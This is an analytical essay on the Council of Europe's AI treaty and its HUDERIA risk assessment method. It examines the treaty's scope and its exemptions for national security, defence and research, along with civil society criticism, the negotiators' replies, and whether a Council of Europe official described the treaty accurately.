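An obvious objection to HUDERIA is that organisations can skip it or fill it in as a formality. The engineering company would be rating software it had already spent money on, and would have an interest in a low risk rating. It could also choose not to consult applicants. HUDERIA encourages users to publish their findings, but nobody outside the company has to check them. The treaty's binding duty to manage risk would remain if a country ignored HUDERIA, but that duty is not yet in force and leaves governments some choice over private companies.

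Defenders of the method reply that its flexibility makes it usable. Small companies and town councils have few lawyers or AI specialists and might not manage a long compulsory procedure. Ascensi Sala said that training and a shared library of knowledge would help such organisations, and argued that clear rules and methods do not hold back innovation. The CAI also discussed an online tool to guide users through the process.

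At EuroDIG, Jasper Finke, who headed Germany's delegation but was speaking personally, called the treaty's general principles a starting point for national legislators. Governments could also use HUDERIA as a starting point, for instance by requiring an assessment before a public body buys hiring software. The Model's preface allows for states to adopt their own versions.

This is a good answer to the worry that companies will skip the assessment, but only in countries whose governments act on it. It is a weaker answer to the worry that the assessment will become a formality, because a company can fill in a compulsory form as carelessly as a voluntary one. To prevent that, someone outside the company would have to read the assessment and have the power to demand changes.

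## The treaty's exemptions and how Berge described its reach

Berge said in Seoul that the treaty and HUDERIA protect human rights "across the lifecycle of AI technology". The treaty's reach depends on Article 3, which determines whose AI activities it covers and for what purposes. Civil society groups were objecting to exemptions more than a year before negotiators finished the text.

### What Article 3 covers

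Each Party to the treaty must apply it to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf (Council of Europe, 2024), so a government cannot avoid the treaty by hiring a contractor to run its software. The treaty's explanatory report, which is a guide to the text and not an authoritative interpretation, defines a public authority as any public body, from a town council to a supranational institution, or any private person exercising official powers (Council of Europe, 2024).

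The rule for other private actors, such as banks, shops and AI developers, is looser. Each Party must "address risks and impacts" from these actors' activities, but it chooses how. It can apply the treaty's main obligations to them, including those on remedies and risk management, or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies the treaty, and can change it at any time.

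The other measures need not include a new law. The explanatory report mentions voluntary measures, so a government might rely partly on a code of conduct that companies can decline to follow. The drafters expected governments that took this route to develop their approach over time but set no deadline. Even so, a government that did nothing about private companies would breach the treaty.

A Party does not have to apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", whether a public agency or a company carries them out. These activities must still be consistent with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. But governments already have those human rights duties under other treaties. The exemption frees them from what this treaty adds, such as the duties to assess an AI system's risks and to have an independent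 body oversee compliance.

The treaty covers ordinary police work as long as national security is not at stake. It also covers the civilian uses of "dual-use" systems, which have security uses too.

The treaty exempts research and development on AI systems not yet "made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once developers release a system, it should in principle comply with the treaty, including in its design. The text does not define "made available", so it is unclear whether the exemption covers a model that a company uses only internally.

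The treaty does not cover national defence. The drafters took the wording of this exemption from the Council of Europe's founding Statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's work. Unlike the national security clause, the exemption has no conditions, although other international law still applies to armed forces.

Governments cannot add their own exemptions. The treaty allows only one reservation, which is for federal countries. Their central governments must apply the treaty but may only have to encourage their states or provinces to do the same.

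### One facial recognition system, seven uses

Whether the treaty covers facial recognition software depends on who uses it and why. These hypothetical examples are set in a country where the treaty is in force.

| User and purpose | Does the treaty apply? |
|---|---|
| City police looking for a robbery suspect | Yes |
| A security firm checking visitors to the town hall under a city contract | Yes, because the firm acts for a public authority |
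| A supermarket looking for known shoplifters | The government must address the risks, but can choose other measures over the treaty's main obligations |
| An intelligence agency looking for a foreign spy | Only if the government chooses to apply it |
| An army identifying enemy soldiers | No |
| A laboratory testing an unreleased version on volunteers' photographs | Probably not |
| The same laboratory testing it on passengers at a railway station | The research exemption no longer protects it, because the test could interfere with privacy |

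The boundary between police work and national security is the hardest to draw. Suppose police scan faces at a demonstration. If they are looking for someone who broke a window, the treaty applies. If the government believes a hostile state is behind the demonstration, it may treat the same scan as a national security activity and not apply the treaty. The text does not define national security, so the government that benefits from the exemption is the first to judge whether it applies.

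A demonstrator in a Council of Europe member state could still rely on the European Court of Human Rights and its *Glukhin* ruling, which Berge cited in Warsaw, but a demonstrator in Canada or Japan would depend on national law and other human rights treaties.

### What civil society groups asked for

In AlgorithmWatch's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (28 January 2023), seven organisations, including Access Now, the European consumer group BEUC and CAIDP, supported a global treaty but wanted it to cover the public and private sectors "without blanket exemptions". They asked the negotiators to include national security and dual-use systems. They also wanted compulsory, published impact assessments for public bodies and a ban on uses with unacceptable risks, such as those leading to mass surveillance in policing or migration.

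Civil society groups wrote to the committee again on 4 July, according to the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023). The Center represented a body of international non-governmental organisations on the committee. This letter gave both national defence and national security as examples of blanket exemptions, and asked for independent oversight and enforcement.

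The groups got part of what they wanted. The national security clause has conditions, dual-use systems are partly covered, and each Party must have independent domestic oversight. But the treaty gives defence the kind of blanket exemption they opposed. It also does not ban any uses of AI or require public bodies to publish impact assessments.

The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) shared the groups' view on companies. In its 2024 text on the draft treaty, PACE said it had "always considered that private actors should fall within the scope". It also proposed limits on the national security clause and urged member states to apply the treaty fully to private actors when they ratified it, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. The final text leaves each government to decide whether to apply the treaty fully to private actors.

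### Criticism of the final text

Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at ECNL, called the treaty's principles and obligations "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that they raised serious questions about legal certainty and enforcement, SecurityWeek reported. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, called the treaty a "missed opportunity" and "largely declarative", according to Computing's *AI patch-up*. Its representatives had been part of the EU delegation at the talks.

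Vladislava Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, gives a more mixed assessment in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). She reviewed the published negotiating documents and found that the drafters had lowered the level of protection, particularly by regulating private actors only indirectly.

But Stoyanova does not accept that general wording necessarily makes the obligations weak. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the treaty does not sort systems into risk categories, which Stoyanova attributes to the treaty's higher level of abstraction. The treaty's principles could also help judges develop human rights law, since the Strasbourg court often draws on other treaties. That could make the treaty matter more than its critics expect, but only if suitable cases reach the court and the judges choose to use it.

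Wade Hoxtell of the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank, interviewed people about the negotiations. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), he concludes that the exemptions for national security and "most private sector activities" will probably limit the treaty's effectiveness. This overstates the private sector exemption, because every Party must do something about the risks from private companies. The stronger criticism is that the treaty sets no clear minimum for what a government must do.

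### The negotiators' defence

The negotiators' main reply was that very different countries had to agree. Mario Hernández Ramos, who led Spain's delegation and later chaired the CAI, made this point in Strasbourg in May 2025. Digital Watch's *Opening Plenary* (2025) summarizes him as saying that the committee had to balance detailed rules against consensus, and ended up with general principles and minimal obligations for the private sector.

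Thomas Schneider, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the negotiations, described "hard fights" over whether to write a treaty for Europe or for the world. In the machine-made transcript in EuroDIG's *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights* (2024), he recalls that critics in the media thought him too welcoming to non-European countries. He answered that most AI systems come from outside Europe, so a purely European treaty would leave out most of their developers' home countries.

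David Fairchild, who led Canada's delegation, told the same audience that the treaty requires a country to have a cat that catches mice, whatever the cat's colour or the length of its tail. This is a reasonable defence of letting governments choose how to regulate private companies, if the measures they choose work. It does not justify the exemptions for national security and defence, where the treaty does not require any such measures.

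In Riyadh that December, according to Digital Watch, Fairchild said that the negotiators could have produced a stronger treaty or a weaker one, and that Canada saw the result as a fine balance. Mauricio Gibson of the British government said there that too much detail would have made it harder for many countries to join. He also defended the research exemption, which he said did not exclude every form of research and included "a limitation and a safeguard". This matches the treaty's text, under which a test that could interfere with people's rights loses the exemption.

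According to Hoxtell, the United States pressed for the flexibility on companies, with support from Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. Congress was still debating its approach to AI, and American officials wanted the treaty to regulate only public uses. European negotiators could accept the flexibility because the AI Act would bind EU countries whatever the treaty required.

All four countries that pressed for flexibility have signed the treaty, but none had ratified it by October 2026. The concession may have helped win their signatures, although nobody can know whether they would have refused a stricter text.

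### What the EU declared about private companies

When the EU ratified the treaty in May 2026, it chose the stricter option for companies. In a declaration reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database, it committed to applying the treaty's main obligations to private actors that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there. It said it would do so through the AI Act, and that other EU laws may contribute.

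The declaration probably changes little for those companies, since the AI Act was already law. Stoyanova notes that in 2024 EU governments decided to implement the treaty "exclusively through" the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The commitment matters more as a precedent, because it shows other governments that a large economy can accept the full obligations for its private sector.

Norway made the same choice when it signed, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without specifying any. If both ratified on those terms, Norway would have to apply the treaty's main obligations to the supermarket in the table, but Ukraine could use another approach. The database lists no declarations from the other 18 signatories, which can wait until they ratify to make one.

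### Berge on who wrote the treaty

In Kyoto in October 2023, Berge said European experts, civil society and private sector representatives were "leading and contributing to" the treaty. He called it "crucially important" that the process had not been limited to governments, because it needed outside expertise.

According to the explanatory report, 68 civil society and industry representatives took part as observers. But the January statement pointed out that the groups behind it were "not part of the drafting group", and the July letter, which ECNL published three months before Berge spoke, expressed deep regret that states had excluded them from that group.

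The timing made his description more misleading. According to a decision that Stoyanova cites, the committee had asked its secretariat in June 2023 to arrange informal meetings of the drafting group until December, where states would look for solutions to outstanding issues in the draft. So while Berge was praising the openness of the talks, governments were discussing some of the hardest questions in confidential sessions, and civil society was contributing to the treaty but not leading the work.

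### "Enforceable obligations"

In London in December 2025, Berge said that the treaty was "designed to translate democratic values into enforceable obligations". "Obligations" is accurate, since the treaty will bind its Parties once it is in force, but whether anyone can enforce them depends on what a Party does domestically.

Suppose the supermarket's software wrongly identifies a customer as a shoplifter and the staff ban her. If her government applies the treaty's main obligations to companies and the system can significantly affect human rights, she can use the treaty's remedies to complain and contest the decision. If her government has chosen other measures, she might have only a voluntary code and any existing privacy or discrimination law.

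The treaty is even harder to enforce against a government. Each Party chooses its own oversight body, which must work independently but can sit inside a government department, according to the Council of Europe. The body must have the necessary powers, but the treaty does not specify whether these include issuing fines or stopping the use of a system.

The treaty has no dedicated international court, and the recommendations of the Conference of the Parties are not legally binding. The treaty sets no interval for the Conference's meetings, though Fairchild described them as annual. A Party can leave the treaty with a little over three months' notice.

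The duties closest to Berge's "democratic values" have some of the treaty's weakest wording. Parties must take measures "to ensure" that AI activities are consistent with human rights obligations, but for democratic institutions and processes they need only take measures that "seek to ensure" or "seek to protect". A government whose measures fail to protect those institutions could therefore still comply with the treaty.

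Berge's phrase is defensible if he meant that governments should turn the treaty into national laws that regulators and courts can enforce, but it is too strong as a description of the treaty itself. The word "binding", which he also used in London, would have been enough. Thirteen days earlier in Seoul, he had stayed closer to the text by calling the treaty's standards "adaptable to national contexts".

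Berge did not mention the exemptions in either speech. In London he warned that AI surveillance had "significant implications for privacy and freedom", but did not say that governments could leave surveillance for national security outside the treaty. He appears never to have answered critics of the exemptions directly in public. Some negotiators did, but they were speaking about their own work, and their arguments are not evidence of his views.
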